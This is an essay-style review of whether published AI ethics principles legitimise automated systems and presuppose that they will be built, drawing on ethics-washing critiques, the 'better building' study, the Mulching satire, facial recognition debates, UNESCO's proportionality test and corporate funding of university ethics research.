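# Tech-ethics frameworks as legitimation: do AI principles entrench the assumption that automation should be improved rather than refused?

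## What are tech-ethics frameworks, and what does it mean to say that they legitimise?

A tech-ethics framework is a published set of principles on how people ought to develop and use a technology, together with any boards, checklists or reviews attached to those principles. Companies, governments, universities and professional bodies have issued hundreds for artificial intelligence (AI), most since 2016. The people who write them generally hope to steer developers away from harm. Critics say the frameworks legitimise AI systems, meaning that they help the public and lawmakers to accept systems that nobody has shown to deserve acceptance. This criticism takes several forms, and people often take evidence for one form as evidence for another.

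### What the documents contain and who writes them

The principles tend to be short. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) quotes "AI systems should treat all people fairly" and "AI should be socially beneficial" from the statements of companies such as Microsoft, Google and IBM. A list from March 2019, one of five set side by side in *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019), includes "AI must not infringe on privacy or undermine security".

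Organisations supplement their principles with teams, boards and practical tools. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind and Axon, which makes equipment for police forces, have set up ethics teams or advisory boards. Several companies have released software toolkits for checking a system's fairness. Two non-profits, the Institute for the Future and the Omidyar Network, produced a set of prompts and checklists called the Ethical OS Toolkit. Green thinks the corporate boards lack the authority to veto a project.

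Governments soon adopted principles too. In May 2019 the 36 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and six other states adopted a common set. Three days later a state-backed academy in Beijing released fifteen principles of its own. UNESCO followed in November 2021 with a recommendation that 193 member states adopted, according to the survey *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025).

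Several teams have tried to count the documents. Jessica Fjeld led a Harvard study of 36 prominent ones, of which 16 were from 2018, by Green's account. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalled that early that year she felt she was hearing of a new set "every other day". *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84, and *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200.

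Comparing these totals is a poor way to measure growth, because the teams selected documents differently. Fjeld's team picked prominent documents, while Corrêa's merged two existing inventories, searched the web for more and included guidance on data science and robotics. The dates within each collection are better evidence of growth. Of Jobin's 84 documents, 88% came out after 2016, and 129 of Corrêa's 200 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018.

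Companies wrote 19 of the 84 documents, government agencies wrote 18, and a federation of trade unions wrote one. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34, and no African or South American country issued any of its own. In the larger collection of 200 documents, companies and governments again lead, with 24% each. About 98% of those documents offer soft law, meaning guidance that creates no legal obligation. Corrêa and colleagues found that even governments, which can legislate, proposed binding rules in fewer than a fifth of their documents.

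The frameworks largely name the same principles. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity appeared in six. The documents agree less on what these principles mean. In an example Corrêa and colleagues take from Fjeld's study, a 2018 Chinese white paper treated collecting personal data beyond what people had consented to as compatible with privacy, while an Indian strategy paper called for the population to become aware enough of the issue to give effective consent.

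The boom followed a run of scandals. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, an algorithm used in American criminal courts, mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. Fraudulent stories also spread across social media during that year's US presidential election. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a firm that profiled voters for political campaigns, had collected the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. They also revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven, and that the data company Palantir was writing software to help immigration officers with deportations. The same year, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Corrêa and colleagues say that events like these may have fed the boom, and more money for AI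 research probably played a part. Green notes that many people in the industry and in universities blamed the harms on engineers' inattention to ethics. A statement of principles is the natural remedy if that diagnosis is right, but someone who blamed business models or weak law would have proposed a different one.

### Deserving acceptance and receiving it

To legitimise a thing can mean to make it rightful or to get people to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls the first sense normative and the second descriptive. In the normative sense, a government is legitimate if its power is justified, and its subjects' opinions do not settle whether it is. The German sociologist Max Weber used the word descriptively. For him, a regime is legitimate when its participants hold "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige".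 He traced that belief to tradition, the charisma of rulers or trust in legality. It interested him as an explanation of behaviour, since people who have faith in an order act more predictably than people who obey out of self-interest or habit.

Sociologists later extended Weber's sense of legitimacy from states to organisations. The definition they most often quote is Mark Suchman's from 1995, which describes legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within "some socially constructed system of norms, values ...". This definition depends entirely on what an audience thinks, so a company could meet it while doing great harm, provided the people around it did not notice or mind.

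*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review Suchman co-wrote, has since revised the definition. It drops "desirable", because the word invites confusion with status and reputation. It also distinguishes four conditions an organisation can be in: people may take it for granted without examining it ("accepted"), examine it and approve ("proper"), argue about it ("debated") or reject it ("illegitimate"). Legitimation is the process by which an activity moves towards acceptance or approval, whether or not it deserves to. In these terms, the scandals moved much of the technology industry from accepted to debated, and the critics suspect that published principles help to move it back.

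The critique needs both senses of "legitimise". If a hospital's ethics framework persuades patients to accept excellent diagnostic software, it has usefully informed them and nobody has been wronged. If the software is dangerous but the framework changed nobody's mind, the complaint is against the software. Critics of the framework have to show three things that counting documents cannot establish: that acceptance rose, that the framework helped to raise it, and that the system did not merit it.

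Showing that a system did not merit acceptance may not require a moral theory that everyone shares. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, holds that a power relationship is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. A critic could therefore ask patients whether, by their own standards, they would still accept the software if they knew what the ethics review had covered and what it had left out.

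### From greenwashing to ethics washing

The usual name for undeserved acceptance of this kind is ethics washing, which means using the language of ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without a matching change in conduct. The word comes from "whitewash" by way of "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in a 1986 essay. According to NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?*, Westerveld was visiting a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotel money. Scientific American's *Corporations Should Mean What They Say on Sustainability* defines greenwashing as promoting an impression of environmental friendliness with no sincere effort behind it. The hotel doesn't quite fit that definition, since reusing towels does save some water, but the irony of the notice annoyed Westerveld.

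Wagner (2018) used the term "ethics washing" in the subtitle of *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, and credited it to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner's example came from another conference, where a member of DeepMind's ethics team insisted that the company behaved ethically. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this. Wagner concluded that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'".

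Later definitions of ethics washing differ. Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, defines it as appearing to take a worry seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British stamp of product quality). Green includes resistance to government regulation in the definition. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, likewise connects the shallow appearance of ethical behaviour with support for deregulation. Floridi, in definitions that Morley and colleagues reprint, separately defines "ethics shopping" as picking principles from the many on offer to justify what one already does.

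Someone who accuses a company of ethics washing may mean that it is acting in bad faith, obstructing the law, or both. The term also implies that somebody is hiding something, so it fits badly when a designer has nothing to hide but has never asked whether the system should exist.

### Three separate claims

The insincerity claim is that organisations publish principles they do not intend to follow when doing so would require a sacrifice. A broken principle does not prove this, because people also break principles through incompetence, or because the wording is too vague for anyone to tell what would count as keeping them. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that the framework documents have meaningfully changed the ethical design of systems, but sincere efforts can also fail. Better evidence would be internal correspondence, or a pattern in which a company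 keeps its principles only when doing so requires little sacrifice. The claim becomes weaker whenever a company gives up a significant amount of money to keep a principle, especially if no journalist or employee was pressing it to.

The delay claim holds that voluntary principles weaken or postpone binding law, whatever the motives behind them. It is true only if a law would have arrived sooner, or in a stronger form, without the principles. Nobody can observe that alternative history directly, so this is the hardest of the claims to test. Wagner's example was the European Commission, which proposed to base ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it did not simply enforce the Charter. He argued that treating rights as ethical guidance turns them into "potential fundamental rights", which become binding only after enough people have visibly violated them.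 The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the Commission's expert group, later made a similar charge.

The high share of soft law among the documents does not settle whether frameworks delay legislation, since guidance can come before legislation and prepare for it. Evidence against the delay claim would include statutes that adopted the content of earlier principles, or jurisdictions with many frameworks that legislated no later than comparable jurisdictions without them. A framework's own terms can also lower the risk. Wagner's six criteria for a serious framework include independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

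The presumption claim is that even people who write AI principles sincerely take it for granted that a system will be built and ask only how to improve it. The claim can apply even to an honest, tightly regulated company. Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark named this attitude "better building". Morley and colleagues show how natural it is, and there is no reason to doubt their good faith. They open by observing that ethical concerns about machine learning "threaten to put a halt to the advancement of beneficial applications" unless people handle them properly, and so they treat the halt as the danger and ethics as the way to avoid it.

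The presumption claim is true of a framework only if nothing in its text or procedures allows the answer "do not build this". A review that has stopped projects for reasons no redesign could fix would be evidence against the claim, as would a principle that rules out a whole class of uses. A defender of the framework can also accept the claim but deny that it describes a fault. Principles written for engineers may properly leave the question of whether to build to elected bodies, but this defence depends on whether those bodies ever consider it.

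### A city ranks its benefit claimants

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the claims. A city buys software that ranks welfare recipients by their estimated likelihood of fraud, so that investigators know whom to visit first. The city has published AI principles and has a panel to apply them.

Suppose that the panel's first duty is to decide whether the city should rank claimants at all, and that legislators pass a national law on automated benefit decisions on schedule, paying no attention to the city's principles. But senior managers have privately agreed to ignore the panel if it threatens the savings they expect. The panel decides against ranking, and the managers sign the contract anyway. Only the insincerity claim holds here, because the managers never meant to abide by the panel's decision. The framework did require the panel to consider the right question, and it did not delay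 the law.

In another version of this case, the managers are honest. They accept the panel's refusal and cancel the purchase, at some cost. The city becomes a model of good practice, and national legislators shelve their bill because they conclude that cities can govern themselves. Neighbouring cities, with no panel and no law to stop them, buy the same software. Here only the delay claim holds, and the framework does harm because it worked well enough to make a law seem unnecessary.

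In a last variation, only the presumption claim holds. The managers are honest, and the bill passes on time and at full strength, requiring cities to test such software for bias and to tell claimants about it. The panel meets every month. It finds that the software wrongly flags disabled claimants more often than others, delays the launch by six months and pays to have the fault fixed. No one at any meeting asks whether a city should sort its poorer residents by suspicion in the first place, because the first question on the panel's form is how the system will be tested.

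The distinction that organisation scholars Hirsch and Andrews drew in 1984 between performance and value challenges, which Deephouse and colleagues revive, fits this last city well. A performance challenge accuses an organisation of doing its job badly, while a value challenge disputes whether the job is worth doing. The panel fully met the performance challenge, and claimants who hear of its work may well trust the ranking more than before. But that work, though thorough, does not answer a resident who objects to being ranked at all.

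## How can a list of principles presuppose that a system will be built?

The city panel that repaired its fraud software never asked whether to rank claimants, because its form began with testing. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) looked for the same gap in real documents, seven prominent statements on ethical AI. They concluded that none of the statements offers "not building" as an alternative, and that they offer what the paper calls "better building" instead.

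### Seven statements, 2015 to 2018

Greene and colleagues used frame analysis, a method communications researchers use to work out what a text emphasizes and what it leaves out. They were looking for what the sociologist Gabriel Abend calls a moral background, meaning the assumptions about what ethics is and how it works that lie behind any particular rule. For example, two engineers may disagree about how much error to tolerate in a medical system while both assuming that engineers should decide.

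The earliest of the seven statements in the sample came from OpenAI in December 2015. The latest was *The Toronto Declaration*, which the digital rights group Access Now prepared with Amnesty International and launched on 16 May 2018. Academics and AI practitioners in Montreal wrote the Montreal Declaration. Three more statements came from the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft; the Center for Humane Technology, founded by former industry insiders worried about addictive design; and FATML, a research community concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The seventh was the police supplier Axon's announcement of its ethics board.

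The lead author tagged passages in each statement and revised the tags as he went. For example, he tagged a passage about academic credentials "expertise", then later divided that tag into technical, legal and other kinds. The other two authors reviewed the themes and noted where statements diverged. The team recoded in response to some of these differences and ended with seven themes.

| Theme | What Greene and colleagues found |
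|---|---|
| Universal concerns, objectively measured | AI affects everybody, and specialists can measure its harms |
| Expert oversight | Technical experts decide, with some help from lawyers; the public is there to educate and survey |
| Values-driven determinism | AI is coming regardless, yet its makers' values shape it |
| Design as locus of ethical scrutiny | Design decisions need examining; business decisions mostly escape |
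| Better building | The ethical response to a harmful system is a better system |
| Stakeholder-driven legitimacy | Wide consultation makes a decision acceptable, even if the people consulted cannot change it |
| Machine translation | Good systems make their own workings clear |

Several of these themes encourage building AI better rather than refusing it. If AI is coming regardless, refusing to build it achieves nothing, and if only its design is open to question, nobody need examine the customer or the purpose. The Partnership on AI told readers that AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market. A reader who accepts that can still ask how to soften the disruption, but hardly whether to cause it. Greene and colleagues also noticed that the statements framed doing something new as a moral duty but mentioned not doing something only as a suggestion, if at all.

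Greene and colleagues found two partial exceptions. The Partnership's tenets oppose technologies that would violate international conventions or human rights. *The Toronto Declaration*, in the version they read, says that companies "should consider not deploying" a system where the risk of rights violations is too high or impossible to reduce. Greene and colleagues are right that this is weak, since a company could consider not deploying a system and then deploy it anyway. But they are wrong that the statements contain no other red lines for companies or governments. The same version of the Declaration says that governments "must refrain" from using tools that discriminate or otherwise harm human rights, and that they should keep unaccountable "black box" systems out of high-risk settings.

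The drafters later strengthened the sentence about companies too. Under the version of *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems* now on the declaration's website, companies facing such risks "should not deploy" the system in that context, and governments must "refrain altogether" from discriminatory tools. These clauses still mostly concern deploying and using systems, so a company remains free to build one and look for another buyer. The declaration also urges governments and companies to promote machine learning where it helps people exercise their rights.

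Greene and colleagues studied only seven of hundreds of documents, chosen for their prominence. One person did the first round of coding, and the paper gives no measure of how far a second coder would have agreed. Some of the material reveals a company's attitude but isn't a statement of principles, such as the Axon chief executive's remark to the Washington Post that it would be "naive and counterproductive" to deny police the new technologies. The sample also stops just before Google published its AI principles in June 2018, which included a short list of applications that the company said it would not pursue. The study therefore supports a modest historical claim, that the best-known early statements seldom raised the option of not building a system.

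### The presumption argument

Silence about not building is a fact about texts. Turning it into a complaint about what organisations do takes several more steps, which Greene and colleagues do not lay out one by one. The argument seems to need at least these premises:

1. AI principles tell people how to design, test and run a system, and name no circumstances in which they should leave it unbuilt.
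2. People who apply the principles take the system's existence as given, although they could have read each principle as a condition that applies only if someone builds it.
3. Once a system meets the principles, its makers regard the ethical questions about it as answered, and nobody else asks whether it should exist.
4. Some systems are wrong however well anyone designs them, and some of those can meet the principles.

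**Conclusion:** organisations that sincerely follow their principles will build some systems they ought to have refused, and those systems will carry an ethical endorsement.

The argument does not require anyone to act in bad faith. Greene and colleagues tested premise 1, and it is nearly right for their sample. The other premises concern how people read principles, what they do afterwards and which systems are wrong, and coding documents cannot establish them.

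### Two readings of "the system should be fair"

Most frameworks contain some version of the sentence "the system should be fair". This can mean that the system should be fair if anyone builds it, or that someone will build it and it should be fair.

The readings treat three possible outcomes differently: a fair system, an unfair system and no system. Under the conditional reading, only the unfair system breaks the rule, so an organisation that cancels the project complies as fully as one that builds a fair system. Under the presuming reading, the principle ranks the fair system above the unfair one but does not cover the option of building none. Cancelling then looks like opting out of the principle rather than complying with it, and earns no credit.

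English grammar supports reading the principles as presuming that a system will be built. Linguists say that a phrase like "the system" presupposes that the thing exists or will exist. This presupposition remains when the sentence becomes a question or a denial, so "Should the system be fair?" and "The system need not be fair" both presuppose a system. Someone who objects to the whole project therefore can't say so by answering yes or no. She has to interrupt and reject the question, which is harder to do in a meeting.

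Grammar doesn't settle whether a principle presupposes that a system will be built, though. Signs on London Underground escalators have long said that dogs must be carried. Passengers understand that this applies only if they have a dog, because they know that travelling without one is ordinary. Project teams would presumably read their principles conditionally too if leaving a system unbuilt were just as ordinary.

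The presupposition often comes from how the principles are used, not from the list itself. The framework may reach the team after the organisation has approved a budget and chosen a supplier. The people who apply it may be engineers, who can change the training data but cannot cancel the contract, so they can follow the instruction to "be fair" only by redesigning the system. Testing adds to the pressure to build, because a fairness test requires a system's outputs, and a cancelled project has none.

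Another reason people assume a system will be built is the belief that the technology is coming anyway. Tech Policy Press' *AI Surveillance and Suspicion* describes how people in the industry think about software that claims to recognise emotions or identify people by their walk: someone will eventually build it somewhere, "so why not here and now?" This is a bad inference as it stands. A city in Ohio can do harm by buying the software even if a city in Texas would have bought it too, and if everyone acts on the prediction, they help make it true. The argument has some force when a rival is ready to sell the same customer a worse version next week, because refusing would then leave the people affected with a less fair system. But that depends on the particular rival and customer, and a general claim that the technology is coming doesn't identify either.

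Premise 2 is therefore plausible for a team that receives its principles late, has little authority and feels strongly that the system is inevitable. It is much less plausible for a purchasing committee that meets before anyone has signed a contract. Researchers could test the premise fairly cheaply by giving some teams a list of principles and others the same list preceded by the question "should we do this at all?", then counting how many projects each group stopped. Greene and colleagues studied only documents, so they have no evidence of this kind.

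### A fair way to mince the elderly

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) satirizes the idea that a system is acceptable once it meets the principles (premise 3). Keyes, Hutson and Durbin pose as researchers advising Logan-Nolan Industries, an invented company that turns old people into food. An algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, a computer vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. The researchers' task is to make the system fair, accountable and transparent.

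They start with a fairness audit on 900 photographs. The algorithm tags 44.6% of white cisgender men as worthy of mulching, but only 11.2% of African-American cisgender women and 1.1% of white non-binary people. Alarmed that white men are tagged so often, the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. Afterwards the rate for every group is between 41.2% and 56.9%, and the researchers call the results far fairer.

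The rate for white men has not changed, while the rates for all 29 other groups in the table have risen to meet it. Because fairness in this sense concerns only the differences between groups, a rate of zero for everybody would have been perfectly fair, and fairer than the engineers' result, but it would have meant closing the plant. The researchers never consider that option, and their omission is a numerical example of the presuming reading.

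Next, for accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to say whether the selection was a mistake, and anyone who objects in time goes through to customer services. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company will supply another elderly person of equal or greater wholesomeness at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, including how many birthday cards the person received. The company also runs a public website, which it likes because it brings in more data, where people can upload their own photographs and try the model.

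Near the end, the authors state the criticism outright. They say a disquieted reader might accuse them of treating a moral obscenity as a fault of implementation and, by working with the company, of "legitimising their actions with the stamp of scientific approval". They reply that they are simply researchers.

"A Mulching Proposal" uses an invented counterexample to show that a system can be fair, accountable and transparent in the usual technical senses and still be monstrous. One counterexample is enough to prove that, but a satire can't show that anybody believes otherwise. The paper also uses a convenient list. Most of the frameworks that Jobin and colleagues counted also include non-maleficence, and a reviewer applying "do no harm" would have rejected Logan-Nolan Industries' system immediately. A defender of frameworks can fairly say that the satire refutes a three-item checklist. Still,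 "do no harm" is easy to apply to a machine that minces people, but most real projects harm some people and help others. A reviewer who compares the new system only with a worse version of itself will find that it reduces harm.

In a sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service*, Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026), including Keyes and Hutson, apply the same joke to a newer technique, pluralistic alignment, which tries to make language models reflect communities' differing values. Their invented product, ValueMulch, learns whom each of 32 communities would prefer to see mulched and matches those preferences closely. The narrators treat a community's preferred rate for each group as the "ground truth" and report their errors to two decimal places. One resident is grateful: "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill". The narrators take this as evidence that people forced to choose between an unaligned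 system and a pluralistic one prefer the pluralistic one.

Consulting a community makes refusal possible only if the questionnaire has a place for it and somebody with authority acts on the answer. The narrators in Hong and colleagues' paper notice that a town opposed to mulching would get anti-mulching results from a properly aligned model, and remark that they never want that. They also rule refusal "out of scope" because other researchers already cover it. In a footnote, Hong and colleagues step out of character to say that they do not think all alignment work is evil. They object to treating the choice of values as a technical problem when that allows harmful systems to go ahead.

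### Whom does better face recognition serve?

Premise 4, that some systems are wrong however well designed, is easy to accept for a system that minces the elderly, because everyone agrees that is wrong. It is harder to accept for face recognition, which plenty of people want. By 2018 audits had found that commercial face analysis worked worst on darker-skinned faces, and the industry set out to fix that. On 26 June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had improved its software's performance across skin tones. The same day the sociologist Alondra Nelson, whom Greene and colleagues quote, wrote on Twitter that people must stop confusing inclusion in more diverse surveillance systems "with justice and equality".

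*Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) had made the argument at greater length the previous summer. Nabil Hassein, a programmer who wants to abolish police and prisons, sympathised with Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who had to put on a white mask for a face recognition program to detect her. He supported her group's aims "abstractly", but asked whose interests a system that reliably identifies Black people would serve. Georgetown University researchers had found that half of American adults were in some police face recognition database, and police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Correcting the bias would remove the little protection that Black protesters get from software that fails to recognise their faces.

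Hassein's argument goes further than saying that fairness is insufficient. If Hassein is right, making facial recognition equally accurate for Black people makes some of them worse off, because whether accuracy helps them depends on how the software is used. He proposed that campaigners demand a ban on police use and that programmers develop ways to fool the software, including glasses that hide the wearer's face from cameras.

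One objection is that errors hurt people too. If the software wrongly matches a Black man's photograph to a suspect's, the police may arrest him, and better accuracy on Black faces would make that less likely. Improving the software therefore protects people it would have misidentified but exposes people it would have missed. Which effect is larger depends on how a police force uses the system, and Hassein doesn't try to weigh them. His proposed ban also describes police surveillance technologies as "unreliable", and that reason for a ban becomes weaker as Microsoft improves its software.

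Hassein's stronger argument is about control. *Abstracting Injustice* (2024), an article on surveillance in American criminal justice, makes a more general case for it using neorepublicanism, a school of political philosophy that objects to domination. A person is dominated when somebody else has unchecked power to interfere in her life, even if they never use it. By this standard, a police force with an accurate system and a clean record could still wrong the people it is able to track. This does not lead directly to refusal, because unchecked power can also be remedied by checking it, and the article itself favours more democratic ways of developing and deploying such technology. Premise 4 is therefore more clearly true of face recognition used by a particular police force under particular rules than of the software itself. Hassein would probably agree in part, since he ends by calling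 for new technologies that oppressed communities design and control themselves.

Making the software fairer also places burdens on people before anyone deploys it, because someone has to collect scans of the missing faces. The AI Now Institute reports that people gathering face scans approached Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta and paid them with five-dollar Starbucks gift cards. It questions whether researchers should collect more data about people who already live under heavy surveillance. In *Terms of Inclusion*, Hoffmann borrows the writer Sara Ahmed's idea that people who accept inclusion also consent to its terms. Someone who gives a scan in exchange for a gift card has agreed to be in the dataset but had no part in deciding what it was for.

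An essay by the journalist Breland, excerpted in e-flux, describes a split among campaigners for criminal justice reform who agreed that facial recognition software was biased. Some wanted to train it on more diverse faces. Others wanted to abandon it because they thought it made racist policing look scientific. An ethics framework that includes a fairness principle but no question about the system's purpose favors the first position and leaves out the second.

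### Frameworks that do ask the question

A framework need not presuppose that a system will be built. The writer Tom Chatfield criticises AI codes for looking inside automated systems when the important questions concern what people want from them. In *There's no such thing as ethical AI*, he asks for codes that examine the "necessity of [an AI system's] very existence". UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation partly meets that request.

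UNESCO's proportionality principle limits every stage of an AI system's life to what is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. It also requires a justification for using AI at all. The method must be appropriate and proportional to the aim, must not violate human rights, and must suit the context and rest on rigorous science. The same paragraph rules out AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. A later passage on the environment requires evidence that an application will have its intended effect, or that safeguards can justify its use. Without that evidence, precaution must prevail, and where the environmental damage would be disproportionate, "AI should not be used".

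For the city's fraud software, the test would start with the aim, presumably to recover money from people who were not entitled to it. The city would have to show that ranking claimants is a proportionate way to do this. If random checks or a simpler application form worked about as well, the ranking would be hard to justify, however evenly it treated disabled and other claimants. The resident who objects to being ranked at all would finally have a way to raise that objection. She might still lose, because whoever proposes the system sets the aim, and a necessity test covers whether the means suit it. If ranking catches more fraud than anything else, she must show that it violates her rights or amounts to social scoring.

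So premise 1 is false as a general statement about AI principles, and the exception, UNESCO's Recommendation, is well known. But UNESCO is not neutral between using AI and doing without it. Elsewhere in the Recommendation, it tells states to use AI to improve access to information and to encourage museums and libraries to use it to highlight their collections. A museum director who read the passage on museums but not the one on necessity could conclude that the only open question was which system to buy.

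How officials apply the test matters more than where it appears in the text. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire mainly for officials who buy AI systems, puts the test near the front. Before they reach the sections on safety, fairness or privacy, officials must establish that the Recommendation does not prohibit the project and that AI is proportionate to the goal. The foreword gives "whether automation is the best solution" as an example of a preliminary question. But in the first item on the form, officials must describe the AI system that they "intend to design, develop or deploy". They do this before considering whether to build it, and that order may matter to a team that has already put work into the description. The foreword also presents ethical development as a way to avoid a backlash and let innovation flourish.

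According to Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, the city of Bogotá tried the questionnaire on its chatbot for residents, five public bodies in Peru tried it on systems for purposes such as agriculture and energy regulation, and a private firm in Paraguay tried it on a chatbot for company data. Teams usually needed one or two half-day sessions. They found gaps in privacy and governance, and several called the experience transformative. Apolitical notes that the published record does not detail what changes followed. No one reports that a team dropped a system because automation was the wrong answer. This is weak evidence, since there are so few cases and all of the systems may have been worth having. But if no project ever fails the necessity test, outsiders cannot tell whether the test has any effect.

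Others have begun to separate the decision to build from the rest of the review. ForHumanity's *Proportionality Study* (2025), a draft by an American charity, concerns the decision to develop or buy a system. Legislators can also make this decision for companies, as the EU did when it prohibited certain uses in its AI Act. A company that leaves those uses out of its principles isn't presupposing that such systems will be built, because the law already prohibits them, so the second half of premise 3 fails in those cases. The premise holds where the law doesn't address a use and the company's own review is the only one.

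Some critics think that AI principles presuppose more than that a particular system will be built. In *Politics by Automatic Means*, Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022) argue that AI principles take private ownership and capitalist social relations as given, and so cover only the courses of action that fit within them. A necessity test would not address this assumption, because a firm can have a legitimate aim and a proportionate system while its workers have no say in either. Yet Cole and colleagues go on to draft their own principles for AI at work, hoping to build fairness into technologies from the start, so they evidently do not think that writing principles commits a person to every assumption of the companies that write them. It is hard to see how anyone could improve working conditions this year without taking some things as given, so the objection to a framework has to be that it takes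 the wrong things as given.

### Is "responsible use" a tenable position?

The linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney (2026) call the middle ground between rejecting AI and accepting whatever companies sell "untenable". In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, they describe people in this position, who acknowledge the technology's harms but want to keep a place for responsible use. Their objection challenges the idea that principles can make room for refusal, since that idea suggests there should be a sensible middle position.

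They list six habits of people who defend the technology. Defenders hear criticism of a product as an attack on themselves. They point to people with unmet needs whom the technology might help, and treat doubts about it as indifference to those people. They accuse critics of hypocrisy for eating meat or flying, and warn that strong language will put others off. They cite scientific breakthroughs from fields they don't know, without checking what kind of "AI" was involved. And they claim that they, at least, know how to use the tools carefully.

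Most of this describes how people argue, and a defensive person may still be right. Two of the six points are more substantial. A real need doesn't prove that a chatbot meets it, so anyone who recommends a chatbot for medical advice in a town without a doctor should offer some evidence that the advice is good. Bender and Muldowney also ask how careful users can know that they are safe when they admit the danger to everybody else. That is a fair question, but a programmer can test code that a model wrote, and a historian can compare a transcription with the original page. The point about scientific results depends on the case. Some people do lump different technologies together, but that charge fails where a language model produced the result and others have checked it.

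The best reply to Bender and Muldowney comes from their own advice, which is to stop talking about "AI" as one thing and judge each technology separately. They accept, for example, that optical character recognition, which turns images of text into searchable text, is useful to researchers and has long served journalists. They suggest that a journalist ask what a tool would achieve that existing methods cannot, whether the result outweighs the ethical problems, and what evidence there is that the tool works as advertised. These questions are close to UNESCO's about aim, proportion and evidence, and the answers will sometimes favor using the tool, even when a big AI company sells it. A journalist who asks them honestly and then uses a chatbot for one task but refuses it for another is practicing something very close to responsible use.

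Refusal can also rest on a presumption that doing without a system is the safe default. The Toronto Declaration, which opposes careless automation, says that machine learning could improve diagnosis and make healthcare more widely available. If this is right, a hospital that rejects a good diagnostic system leaves some patients undiagnosed, and they deserve as much of a reviewer's attention as the people a bad system would harm. Bender and Muldowney do tell would-be users to look for other ways to meet the need, at least partly. But patients whose needs remain unmet may want a say in whether those alternatives are good enough.

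Their other objection applies whether or not any particular tool works. They hold that people who defend the middle ground end up "carrying water" for OpenAI, Google and the rest, because every careful user who vouches for some of the technology helps its makers look "not all bad". Someone could use a chatbot blamelessly and still have that effect. The size of the effect depends on whom the public trusts and on what a company gains when respected people agree to work with it.

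## How do companies, universities and advisory boards lend one another credibility?

Few people believe a company that vouches for its own ethics, because it has an obvious interest in doing so. People are more willing to believe a professor or a civil rights campaigner. Over the past decade, technology companies have paid for ethics research at universities, hired some of their critics and invited others to sit on advisory boards. Most people who accuse them of ethics washing underestimate how hard it is to establish whether the companies wanted advice, a good reputation or both.

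### What each side gives

*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade in which companies, universities and campaign groups produce and exchange ethics as a service. *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* (Parviainen) treats large technology companies as the buyers and university ethics labs as the suppliers.

The sums are large for a philosophy department. Parviainen reports that Oxford received at least £17 million from Google in the 2010s. Most of it went on technical research, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, also funded work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for a new centre for AI ethics, and Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. Companies can also offer jobs, joint appointments,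 data and computing power.

Companies can hire people with the knowledge that academics offer in return for funding, but they can't produce independence themselves. A research centre's approval matters to a journalist or a regulator only if its staff could have withheld it, so a sponsor that dictated conclusions would destroy the credibility it was paying for. Companies therefore have a reason to leave researchers alone most of the time. This may also be why, as Parviainen observes, they give money to universities rather than to individual scholars, an arrangement that researchers find easier to defend.

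A company can gain credibility from a university without anyone lying. Suppose the company endows a centre, and the university appoints respected scholars who publish whatever they like, including criticism of the company. The scholars get salaries and a hearing in the industry, and the university gets income to replace shrinking public funds. When a legislator asks what the company is doing about ethics, its lobbyists mention the centre. The legislator may conclude that the company's products have been vetted in some way, although no one at the centre has seen them.

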